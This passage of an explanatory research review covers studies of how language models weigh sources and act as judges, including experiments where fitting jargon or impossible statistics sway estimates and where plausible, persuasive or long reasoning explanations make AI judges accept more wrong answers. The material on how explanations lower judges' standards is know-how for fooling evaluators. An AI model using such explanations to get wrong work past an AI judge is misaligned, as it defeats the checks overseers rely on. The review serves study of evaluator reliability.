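$$\frac{53.5 - 82}{49 - 82} = \frac{-28.5}{-33} \approx 0.86.$$

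A weight of 0 means the model stayed with the consensus, and a weight of 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. Averaging all four sources equally would give the analyst a weight of 0.25, so Sonnet 4.5 relied on the analyst far more than on the other sources.

Such a high weight can be reasonable, since an analyst who has examined 2,400 accounts may well know more than a partner with a gut feeling. Pradhan and Goley agree that it is reasonable to give more weight to a source with a sound method. In this chat, though, the analyst's interval ran from 48.97 to 49.03%, which is too narrow to come from a sample of 2,400 customers.

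### Why the statistics are impossible

An estimated percentage has a margin of error that depends on the size of the sample. For a retention rate of 75% among 2,400 customers, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.0088,$$

or 0.88 percentage points. The 95% interval should therefore reach about 1.7 points to either side, from 73.3 to 76.7%. The interval in the message, 74.97 to 75.03%, reaches only 0.03 points to either side. It is nearly 60 times too narrow, and the analyst would need about eight million customers to justify it. One customer in 2,400 is 0.04 percentage points, so the whole interval covers fewer than two customers.

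The flaws in the other two domains are harder to spot and less clear-cut. The marketing experiment compares 14 regions, some of which see the campaign, and the message reports a p-value of 0.00003. Pradhan and Goley assume a permutation test, which measures how often a random division of the regions would produce a result as extreme as the real one. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so this test cannot give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the message never mentions a permutation test, and a reader who assumed an ordinary test based on the normal curve would find nothing wrong with such a small p-value. The interval beside it, a return of 3.1 to 5.3 dollars per dollar spent, would imply an even smaller p-value for a test of whether the campaign broke even.

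In public health, the suspicious figure is a correlation of 0.97 between virus levels in wastewater and cases seen in clinics. Both measurements are noisy, which limits how closely they can agree. The researchers put the limit at about 0.75, but they also cite published correlations of up to about 0.87. The limit therefore cannot be strict, and a correlation of 0.97 is better described as implausible than impossible.

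### What moved the estimates

When the analyst stood alone, an appropriate method with valid statistics raised the source weight by an average of 0.45 compared with a bare claim. The weight rose for every model, but by quite different amounts.

| Model | Gain over a bare claim from a fitting method with valid statistics | Weight with valid statistics | Weight with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
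| OLMo 3.1 Think | +0.67 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.53 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.41 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.33 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Qwen gave the lone analyst little weight unless he included a method, in which case his weight rose to 0.24, roughly what plain averaging would produce.

Most of the gain in a source's weight came from the description of the method. Valid statistics increased the weight further, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further increase. An analyst who used unfitting jargon had about as little influence as one who made a bare claim.

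Other reasons for caution barely affected the models. Some chats included a source with an obvious conflict of interest, such as a customer who was building a competing product. Disclosing the conflict changed the weight the analyst gave the source by less than 0.02, and giving the first speaker a senior role had no measurable effect.

The 74% is an average over three domains that differ widely. Pradhan and Goley also measured how far the estimate moved when each source switched between its high and low figures, and calculated the analyst's share of the total movement. With four sources, a 25% share means equal influence. The table averages their results over the six models.

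| Analyst's message | Venture capital | Marketing | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Unfitting method (average of with and without its statistic) | 30% | 39% | 48% |
| Fitting method, no statistics | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| Fitting method, impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |
| Fitting method, valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |

These shares are a rougher measure than the source weight because they mix chats where the analyst is alone with chats where others agree with him. Still, a fitting method beat an unfitting one in all three domains. The unfitting method gained a little in venture capital and more in public health, so "almost nothing" describes its effect on lone dissenters better than its effect in general.

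The effect of impossible statistics differed by domain. In venture capital, where a reader can see the flaw from the numbers, they raised the analyst's share less than a third as much as valid statistics did. For Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, the analyst's share in that domain was within a point of what it was with no statistics. In marketing and public health, impossible statistics raised the analyst's share more than valid ones did. That makes sense if the models missed the flaw, since a correlation of 0.97 is stronger evidence than one of 0.71 to anyone who believes it.

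### Which source seems most credible

A precise number might pull a model's estimate towards it even if the model doesn't particularly trust the source. To check this, the researchers asked each model which source it would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. Models chose the lone analyst in 76 to 100% of trials when the analyst cited a suitable method and impossible statistics, compared with 7 to 36% when the analyst made a bare claim. The technical language therefore affected which source the models relied on, not only their numerical estimates.

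The averages again hide that, in venture capital, the impossible interval made Opus 4.5 trust the analyst less. The model chose the analyst in 94% of trials when the message had a fitting method and no statistics, but in only 52% when it had the impossible interval. When the researchers asked which source it trusted least, it never named the analyst if the message had no statistics, but did so 31% of the time if it had the impossible interval.

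Five of the six models chose the analyst with the unsuitable method and its statistic in 26 to 37% of trials, not far above the rate for a bare claim. The sixth, OLMo, chose that analyst in 78% of trials, compared with 9% for a bare claim and 64% for the unsuitable method without a statistic. In marketing, OLMo chose that analyst almost every time.

Yet OLMo's numerical estimates hardly moved towards the same analyst, whose weight was only about 0.06 higher than with a bare claim. The two results are compatible, because the analyst is the only person in the chat who describes any method, and a model might pick him as the best single source and still rate three agreeing sources as more likely to be right. But the first result rules out the claim that unfitting jargon never makes a language model favour a source.

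### Whether the amount of jargon matters

A higher density of technical terms doesn't explain why the fitting messages got more weight in venture capital and marketing. Pradhan and Goley listed 39 such terms and measured what share of each message's words were on the list. The unfitting message had the higher share in both venture capital (15% against 7%) and marketing (14% against 11%). The fitting message had the higher share only in public health.

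Length can't explain much of the contrast in the first two domains either. The fitting and unfitting messages have 25 and 24 words in venture capital and 42 and 40 in marketing. (In public health, the fitting message has 63 words and the unfitting one only 36, so length could have helped there.)

The fitting and unfitting messages also differ in content, which is harder to dismiss. In venture capital, the fitting message mentions 18 months of data from a named source, while the unfitting one gives only the sample size. In marketing, the fitting message describes an experiment in which some regions did not see the campaign, which is a good reason to trust its result. The unfitting one mentions no experiment. The models may have responded partly to these details, not only to whether the method suited the question. That could also help explain why Wan and colleagues found no benefit from technical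 rewrites, though their models were older and their passages came from the web.

### Catching the flaw alone and in the chat

The researchers next showed each model the analyst's message by itself, told the model it was a statistical reviewer, and asked it to look for problems. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each review named the specific flaw or only raised other concerns. One of the researchers independently classified 100 reviews and agreed with Sonnet on 95.

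The models caught the impossible interval in venture capital in 95 to 100% of reviews. Opus 4.5 worked out the standard error and gave the correct interval. Five models caught the implausible correlation in 75 to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. No model identified the flaw in the marketing p-value in more than 23% of reviews. GPT-5.4 had that highest rate, and Haiku 4.5 and OLMo never identified the flaw. For the unfitting methods and their statistics, every model named the mismatch in at least 76% of reviews.

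In the group chat, the models rarely raised these problems. Five of them show the reasoning they write before answering, and another model checked that reasoning for doubts about the analyst's impossible statistics. It found doubts in 12 to 29% of venture capital trials and at most about 6% of trials in the other two domains. These rates are approximate because the checking model and a human reader agreed only moderately on what counted as a doubt.

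Models often endorsed the analyst even when their reasoning included doubts about the interval. In venture capital, this happened in about half to three quarters of such cases. One example is the Sonnet 4.5 estimate of 52 to 55%, for which the model described the interval as suspicious in its reasoning but still recommended giving the analyst "significant weight."

The overall pattern held without reasoning in the three Claude models and Qwen. With reasoning on, three of the four models preferred a suitable method somewhat more strongly and Haiku 4.5 slightly less strongly, but none was better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones.

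### Does the ability exist but go unused?

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models can detect bad statistics but do not use this ability when they combine several sources. This conclusion fits the results better in some domains than in others.

It does not describe marketing, where the models almost never identified the flaw even when told to look for one. They failed to discount the p-value in the chat because they had little ability to detect the flaw, not because they failed to use that ability.

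In venture capital, the models were plainly able to recognize that the analyst's interval was impossible, and some made partial use of that ability. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst no credit for the interval, which is the standard the researchers set for a rational reader. That standard could be stricter, since an impossible interval suggests that the analyst miscalculated or made something up, which should lower trust in the whole message. Opus 4.5 came closest to applying this stricter standard when it chose among sources, but its numerical estimates don't show the same penalty.

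The public health case fits the conclusion best. Opus 4.5 caught the implausible correlation in 96% of reviews, but in the chat it questioned the figure in its reasoning in under 2% of trials. The analyst also gained more influence from the implausible correlation than from a valid one. Four other models show a similar gap. But a correlation of 0.97 may be merely surprising, so giving it some credit is less clearly an error than accepting the interval in the venture capital case.

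The reviews are also a problem because all six models criticised every valid claim too. Naming the specific flaw is a much stricter test than complaining, since a reviewer would not arrive at a standard error calculation by complaining at random. But the published rates do not show how often a reviewer made the same specific complaint about a sound message. This matters most for the unfitting methods, where a model could score perfectly by calling every method jargon or misapplied, because either answer counted as correct.

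The two tasks also differ in their instructions, as well as in the number of sources. One tells the model to act as a statistical reviewer and find problems, and the other asks for a number. A model may therefore miss errors in the chat because it was not asked to look for them, rather than because the other messages impair its ability to find them. When the researchers added instructions to check the statistics in the chat, trust fell for valid figures as well as invalid ones. The models can find faults in two of the three domains, but they do not reliably use that skill to judge which source deserves trust.

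### What the models represent internally

Pradhan and Goley looked for the same pattern inside Qwen and OLMo, whose internal workings are open to inspection. Both models process text through 64 layers, and at each layer they hold a list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. To build one, they averaged the activations for fitting messages and for unfitting ones and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then checked where new messages fell along it.

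The researchers built the probe in one domain and tested it in another, so that it could not succeed by memorising particular words. Its score is how often it ranked a random message of one kind above a random message of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For distinguishing fitting methods from unfitting ones, the average score was 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. For distinguishing valid statistics from impossible ones in the group chat, the scores were 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing. Other probes detected whether a message contained statistics at all, with scores between 0.63 and 0.85.

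Pradhan and Goley also used the probes to test their finding about the amount of jargon. A classifier given only the density of jargon scored 0.33 across domains, worse than guessing, because the unfitting message has denser jargon in two domains and the fitting message has denser jargon in the third. After they removed information about density from the activations, the method probe still scored 0.93 in Qwen and 0.89 in OLMo. Removing information about length lowered the OLMo score from 0.92 to 0.79, so length accounts for part of the signal but not most of it.

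They say that a signal for invalid statistics exists when a model sees the claim alone and collapses in the chat. Their scores for isolated claims are 0.87 and 0.88, but these count a probe that ranks every pair backwards as perfect. A probe built in public health did this when applied to venture capital. Such a result does show that the activations differ, but a model could hardly use them as a general sign of bad numbers. Without this allowance, the average scores are about 0.40 and 0.46, no better than guessing.

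The information was also still present in the chat. A probe built and tested within venture capital could tell OLMo's valid and impossible intervals apart almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995, though it may have detected only the unusual digits. The safer conclusion is that the probes found a common representation of whether a method fits, but no common representation of whether statistics are valid.

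### Which words drive the estimate

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing to see what drives the estimate. They scrambled the tokens of the analyst's description with random noise, which changed the model's prediction. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how much of the original prediction came back. If restoring the activations for a piece of text at some layer brings the prediction back, the model was relying on that text at that layer.

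In Qwen, the description of the analysis mattered most in the lower layers, and by around layer 50 its influence had moved to the position where the model writes its answer. The results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics. The description strongly affected the estimate when the analyst was alone, but had almost no effect when most sources agreed with him. A separate analysis of Qwen's components found none that pushed the estimate away from the analyst when impossible statistics replaced valid ones.

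This supports the behavioural results, but the tracing has limits. The researchers traced Qwen in all three domains but OLMo only in venture capital, and Qwen responded least of the six models to the analyst's description. They also made the model answer immediately, without reasoning. They measured the prediction by the first digit of the estimate, which is awkward in public health, where a rise from 3% to 10.5% changes the first digit from 3 to 1. Tracing two open models also cannot show why Opus 4.5 discounted the impossible interval.

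### Judging the method or recognising the wording

A model may ignore out-of-place jargon because it has inferred that the method cannot answer the question, or just because the message doesn't resemble the way people usually write about customer retention. "Heteroskedasticity", for example, is a common econometrics term that rarely appears in workplace chats about churn. Pradhan and Goley favour the second explanation and describe the models as responding to patterns of wording.

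When models reviewed the unfitting message alone, they could usually name the mismatch, which is evidence that they really evaluate it. But the weight they gave the message in the chat does not seem to depend on whether they could see the mismatch. In venture capital, Opus 4.5 named the mismatch in every review when the message included R² and in 64% of reviews when it did not. The analyst's share of influence was almost the same in both cases, at 32 or 33%.

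The models also failed to penalise the unfitting method. An analyst who makes a bare claim may have used a sensible method, but a message that describes the wrong method makes this less likely. A model that had evaluated the method should therefore give that message less weight than the bare claim. Sonnet 4.5 named the analyst as the least trustworthy source slightly more often with an unfitting method (24 to 32% of trials, against 20%), but Opus 4.5 showed no clear difference, and Qwen and OLMo rated the bare claim as less trustworthy. Unfitting jargon seems mostly not to raise a source's weight, as one would expect if the models give more weight to familiar wording.

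Even the fitting message refers to a Bonferroni correction, which adjusts for making many comparisons at once and has little bearing on a single overall retention rate. The models still gave the message high weight. This is only suggestive, because the message also contained good reasons to trust it.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the wording independently of the method's suitability. One message could describe a sound method in unusual terms, and another could use the field's standard vocabulary to describe a method that cannot answer the question. If a model still prefers the sound method, it is evaluating the method. The experiment with impossible statistics comes close to the second case, and its results were mixed.

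BullshitBench, a test by Arena, a site that ranks language models, also comes close. Its 100 questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics use real terminology in a plausible structure but make no sense. Three judges grade whether the response rejects the question, goes along with it despite flagging a problem, or answers as if nothing were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 rejected 48%, and GPT-4o-mini rejected 2%. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the judges, which may have helped its score, although Arena averages the three judges' grades.

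Some models can now reject well-phrased nonsense most of the time, which would have been hard to guess from GPT-4's ratings in 2023. Models differ so much that a result for one is weak evidence about another, and more reasoning did not reliably help. Rejecting a nonsensical question is also easier in one respect than the group chat task, because the model has no other sources to weigh the nonsense against.

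## Whether explanations lower a judge's standard or blind it to errors

A judge that starts to accept more wrong answers may have become worse at telling them from right ones, or it may tell them apart as well as before but accept more of both. Pradhan and Goley's group chats can't distinguish these possibilities, because source weight measures how far an estimate moves rather than how often a judge is right. In an experiment that can distinguish them, which used questions about images, a coherent explanation mostly made judges more willing to accept any answer. In a text-only experiment with long chains of reasoning from a strong model, judges also lost much of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

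### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory grew out of tasks like watching a radar screen for faint blips. An operator who starts to report more aircraft may have become better at seeing them, or may just be more willing to call any blip an aircraft. Telling these apart requires counting false alarms as well as correct reports.

A judge's correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and its incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers it rejects. A good judge has a high CRR and a low IRR.

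The theory assumes that a single number can represent how correct each answer looks to the judge. Right answers get higher numbers on average, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the numbers in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the distance between the centres of the two curves is the discriminability, $d'$. Zero is set halfway between the centres, so the curve for wrong answers is centred at $-d'/2$ and the curve for right answers at $+d'/2$. The judge accepts every answer above a threshold, the decision criterion $c$, and lowering it makes the judge accept more answers.

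The judge rejects whatever falls below the threshold, so

$$\text{CRR} = \Phi\left(c + \tfrac{d'}{2}\right), \qquad \text{IRR} = \Phi\left(c - \tfrac{d'}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations. The function $z$ reverses this and turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about -1. Applying $z$ to both rates, then subtracting one from the other or averaging them, gives

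$$d' = z(\text{CRR}) - z(\text{IRR}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{CRR}) + z(\text{IRR})\right].$$

A judge that rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a discriminability ($d'$) of 2 and a threshold for accepting answers ($c$) of 0. If its threshold drops by 1 and nothing else changes, it rejects 50% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. If its discriminability halves instead, it rejects 69% of wrong answers and 31% of right ones. The judge accepts more wrong answers in both cases, but it rejects fewer right answers in the first and more in the second, so only its verdicts on right answers distinguish the two changes.

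### Fixed answers, changing explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, applied these formulas to models that take in images as well as text. Each item in their test, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), consists of an image, a question about it and a candidate answer. The judge rates the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and the researchers count the first two ratings as rejection. The judge is not given the official answer, so it has to check the candidate against the image. The researchers present the same item with various explanations and with none.

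The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini supplied one candidate answer to each question, and 96 of these answers were wrong and 84 right. It also wrote three kinds of explanation in support of each answer, whether or not the answer was right:

- a plain explanation, which justifies the answer after the fact;
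- a reasoning trace, which the model produced together with the answer;
- persuasive explanations, which rewrite the trace using one of 41 techniques, such as compliments, threats or expert endorsement.

One question is which country on a chart ends the period with the second lowest GDP per person, and the candidate answer is Ethiopia. According to the plain explanation, Pakistan's line is lowest at the right-hand end of the chart and Ethiopia's is just above it. A judge can check this against the chart.

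The 14 judges were three Google models (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna), and eight smaller open models from the InternVL3.5, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families.

### What the explanations changed

Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones on average. With a plain explanation, they rejected 29.7% and 12.6%. The corresponding values of $z$ are -0.192 and -0.729 before, and -0.533 and -1.146 after. So

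$$d' \text{ goes from } -0.192 + 0.729 \approx 0.54 \text{ to } -0.533 + 1.146 \approx 0.61,$$

$$c \text{ goes from } \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.192 - 0.729) \approx -0.46 \text{ to } \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.533 - 1.146) \approx -0.84.$$

The criterion ($c$) falls by about 0.38, while discriminability ($d'$) barely changes. Cai and colleagues calculate both measures for each judge and then average them, which gives a fall of 0.39 in $c$ and a rise of 0.04 in $d'$. They use the term "plausibility capture" for this greater readiness to accept an answer when it comes with a coherent explanation. The table gives their results for all three kinds of supporting explanation and for two controls.

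| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in $c$ | Change in $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | -0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | -0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | -0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty (control) | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Borrowed from another item (control) | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

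Supporting explanations also changed some verdicts that the judges had given with apparent confidence. Of the wrong answers that a judge called definitely incorrect without an explanation, it accepted 36 to 39% when a supporting explanation was added. It accepted 10% when the added explanation was empty, so random variation between runs accounts for only part of the change.

The averages combine judges that differed greatly. When wrong answers came with an explanation, the open models rejected them about 20 percentage points less often, and four of the six proprietary models rejected them 4 to 13 points less often. The other two proprietary models rejected them more often.

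The claim about discriminability is less certain than the claim about the criterion. For plain explanations, the 95% interval for the change in $d'$ runs from -0.16 to +0.26. Since $d'$ starts at only about 0.54, judges could on average have lost nearly a third of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, or increased it by almost half. They also had little ability to lose, because even with the best possible threshold, a judge with a $d'$ of 0.54 would be right only about 61% of the time on an even mix of right and wrong answers.

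A second set of questions partly addresses this worry. It has 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, each with one right and one wrong candidate answer, and 12 of the judges took part. They did much better on these questions. Without explanations, they rejected 73.0% of wrong answers and 13.7% of right ones, a $d'$ of about 1.7. With plain explanations, written this time by Grok 4.6, the rates fell to 57.5% and 4.0%. By the same arithmetic, $c$ fell by about 0.54 and $d'$ rose slightly, to about 1.9. So judges apply a lower standard when given explanations even if they are fairly good at the task, and there is no sign that the explanations blind them to errors.

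### Why accuracy hides the change

Overall accuracy on the main set fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With plain explanations, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and about 9 more of the 84 right answers, so it gave about 3 fewer correct verdicts out of 180. Gemma 3 27B became more accurate, by 1.7 to 6.7 points depending on the explanation, although its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 points.

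The effect on accuracy depends on the share of candidate answers that are right. If nine in ten were right, the same two changes in rejection rates would raise the average judge's accuracy from 73% to 82%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that explanations help the judge, even though the judge would miss more errors than it did without them. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report verdicts on right and wrong answers separately.

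Whether a lower standard does harm depends on what the judge is used for. If it is used to filter out errors, each additional wrong answer it accepts matters. A lower standard also inflates the score when the judge is used to evaluate a model, and it does so more for a model that explains its answers than for one that only states them.

### Empty and borrowed explanations

To test whether judges accept an answer more readily just because some text accompanies it, the researchers used an empty explanation, which mentions "key visual elements" and "spatial arrangement" but nothing specific to the image. It made judges very slightly stricter. This text scores at university level on a standard readability formula, well above the supporting explanations, so elaborate language alone did not help an answer. However, the control is not quite neutral, because the text ends by drawing its conclusion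 "with moderate confidence", which could itself make a judge more cautious.

The other control paired answers with reasoning traces from different items in the same domain. An answer about one chart might come with an explanation of another, such as a calculation of how Tajikistan's share of the disease burden changed between 2000 and 2009. The vocabulary and style suit the domain, but the content is irrelevant to the question. All 14 judges became stricter, and on average they rejected more than half of the right answers.

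Together, the controls suggest that judges respond to whether an explanation supports the particular answer. This fits the results of the group chats, except that jargon that didn't fit was mostly not penalized there. The mismatch in JUPE is much cruder, since a borrowed explanation is about something else.

On average, persuasive language added nothing to the effect of an explanation. Three language models rated the amount of rhetoric in the explanations from 1 to 5, and for every technique the persuasive explanations scored higher than the plain ones. But across the 41 techniques, the correlation between the amount of rhetoric and the drop in how often wrong answers were rejected was 0.00. When the writer of the explanation could see the image, threats, the technique with the most rhetoric, lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 points, and a dense presentation of information, the technique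 with the least, lowered it by 14.4.

The experiment does not show how judges respond to rhetoric without an argument, because each rewrite had to keep the evidence in the original reasoning and no technique averaged above 3 for rhetoric. In other research, persuasive wording has inflated judges' scores for wrong mathematical solutions.

### Rejecting a right answer for a bad explanation

Under the instructions in JUPE, a judge must decide whether the final answer is correct according to the image. A judge that rejects a right answer because it comes with an unrelated explanation is therefore wrong, since the explanation does not change what the image shows.

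In ordinary life, rejecting an answer because its explanation is unrelated would often make sense. Someone who answers a question about Ethiopia and defends the answer with figures for Tajikistan may have looked at the wrong chart, which makes the answer more likely to be wrong. This inference fails in JUPE because the researchers attached the borrowed explanations to right and wrong answers alike. A judge has no way to detect this, but it could still check the answer against the image and give the result more weight than the mismatched explanation.

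Likewise, a coherent explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers come with coherent explanations more often than wrong ones do. GPT-5.4 mini can defend both right and wrong answers, so its defence of an answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, just as the auxin sentence is weak evidence about the seed coating. An explanation could still help by directing the judge to the relevant part of the image, which should raise $d'$, but on average $d'$ did not clearly rise.

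A reviewer of a scientific argument has to decide whether the data support the claim as well as whether the claim is true. If an author defends a true claim with data about something else, the reviewer is right to reject the argument, even though the same verdict would count as an error in JUPE.

### Easy questions and two resistant models

Explanations can sway judges even when they know the answer. Cai and colleagues tested 14 judges on 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini then wrote deliberately wrong answers with persuasive explanations. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 77% with one, and the rate fell for 11 of the 14. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate was still 6 percentage points lower when the wrong answers came with explanations.

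The effect is about half as large as on the main set, so knowing the answer gives some protection. That protection is incomplete even without an explanation, since Flash-Lite still accepted about 14% of the wrong answers. All the candidates in this set were wrong, so there is no IRR, and the results cannot show whether the judges lowered their standard or became worse at spotting errors.

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted on the main set. Pro became slightly stricter, by 0.11 or 0.12 in $c$, whether the explanation supported the answer or was empty. Borrowed explanations also affected Pro the least of all the judges. Pro seems to decide mostly from the image.

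Luna is a less convincing case. Its criterion moved little, but without explanations it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with a $d'$ of about 0.17. Any ordinary text beside the answer seemed to help, and even an empty explanation raised $d'$ by 0.29. On the everyday scenes, where Luna performed well without explanations, plain explanations lowered its criterion by about 0.25. Pro's criterion fell by only about 0.11 there, and persuasive explanations did not lower it at all.

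These judges worked with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which is not how people would use them for a demanding review. When six of the open models were asked to reason step by step before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.10 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the models answered immediately. The experiment does not show how longer reasoning would affect the proprietary models. Prompts that urged caution helped some judges much more than others.

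### Long chains of reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests whether showing a judge this reasoning helps it, using text-only trivia questions and mathematics problems. The judge received either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. It replied "certain" if it was sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, so doubt counted as a rejection.

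They conclude that weak judges are easily misled, while strong ones can make some use of the reasoning. They report errors as shares of all answers. Dividing by the number of wrong or right answers instead gives the two rejection rates, which are enough to calculate $c$ and $d'$. The table shows the results for Natural Questions, a set of 500 trivia questions. Each cell gives the value without the reasoning, then the value with it.

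| Answers and reasoning from | Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $c$ | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 50%, 14% | 16%, 4% | -0.5, -1.4 | 1.0, 0.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55%, 77% | 9%, 25% | -0.6, 0.0 | 1.5, 1.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71%, 92% | 9%, 44% | -0.4, +0.6 | 1.9, 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 83%, 13% | 6%, 3% | -0.3, -1.5 | 2.5, 0.7 |
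| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88%, 37% | 8%, 22% | -0.1, -0.5 | 2.6, 0.4 |

For the weak judge, Qwen3 8B, the main change is the one seen in JUPE. It accepts far more of everything.

The strong judges improved less than their agreement rates suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the official answers 75.8% of the time without Qwen's reasoning and 84.0% with it. Tu and colleagues take such gains as a sign that strong judges use the reasoning to find errors, but Claude's $d'$ did not rise. Its agreement rose because it became much stricter and 77% of Qwen's answers were wrong. It also rejected more of the right answers, 44% compared with 9% without the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 shows the same pattern.

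On easy school mathematics, a lenient judge scores well because most of the answers it sees are correct. Qwen3 8B got 94% of those problems right. When it judged its own answers with the reasoning visible, its agreement with the official answers rose from 75% to 95% because it accepted 99% of the answers. It also accepted 87% of the wrong ones, up from 40%.

The best evidence that explanations can blind a judge to errors is in the last two rows of Tu and colleagues' main table. When the answers and reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than Qwen3 8B, all six judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o's discriminability ($d'$) dropped from about 2.5 to 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted many more wrong answers and also rejected more right ones, and a shift in threshold alone can't produce both changes.

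Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it is wrong, but they did not test this against other explanations. Either of two differences between the tasks might explain why discriminability collapsed in the trivia experiment and held up in JUPE. A judge of trivia has only its memory to check against, and a fluent chain of false facts may override a weak memory, whereas a judge in JUPE can still see the image. The reasoning chains in the trivia experiment were also long, while JUPE's explanations ran to about 100 words.

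Tu and colleagues also altered the reasoning itself, inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of Qwen's reasoning about trivia. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and Qwen3 8B's from 91% to 61%. The same statements lowered acceptance much less when placed at the end. Irrelevant facts don't make an answer less likely to be right, so the judges were partly reacting to how coherent the text was, as they did with borrowed explanations in JUPE. These figures combine right and wrong answers, so they do not show whether discriminability also changed.

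### People and models reading the same arguments

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, gave the same short arguments to people and to 17 language models, including GPT-4o, o1, several Llama models and the 32B version of DeepSeek-R1. The arguments concerned answers to everyday common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of 200 answers, half of them official answers and half wrong alternatives. Raters scored each answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

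A supporting argument raised people's ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point. It raised the models' ratings of them by 0.8 to 1.0 points, depending on the question set and the group of models. With a supporting argument, the models also rated right answers 0.25 to 0.42 points higher, but people rated them 0.26 to 0.44 points lower.

So the models did roughly what the judges in JUPE did and became more accepting of both right and wrong answers. Their ratings of right answers rose less, but those were already closer to the top of the scale. People's ratings of right and wrong answers moved closer together, which looks more like they became worse at telling them apart. Palta and colleagues suggest that when people read an argument for something obvious, they wonder why it needs one. If they read an explanation of why an answer is plausible, they may conclude that it is only plausible.

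A higher rating for a wrong answer can be reasonable in this experiment. The arguments add no evidence, but they can remind a rater of circumstances in which an unlikely answer would be true. For example, a dropped glass may well bounce if it lands on a trampoline. Whether the rater should then raise the score depends on how likely the trampoline is, which the questions don't specify.

Arguments against an answer had even larger effects, lowering people's ratings of right answers by more than a point on both sets of questions. Language models can therefore persuade people to reject correct common-sense judgments as well as accept wrong ones.

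### From images to scientific arguments

None of these experiments required judges to decide whether data support a scientific claim. The charts and medical images in JUPE come closest in subject, and the judges lowered their standard for both. With a plain explanation, $c$ calculated from the average rates fell by about a third of a point in each domain. The published percentages suggest that the chart figures rest on only 19 wrong answers. But these questions are about what an image shows, and a reviewer who correctly reads that coated plots yielded 0.1 tonnes more still has to decide whether that supports a claimed gain of 0.5.

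Checking a claim may be easier in a paper than in JUPE because the claim and the reported result are both in the text. It may also be harder because the strength of a scientific inference depends on assumptions that the author may not state, whereas an answer about a chart is either right or wrong.

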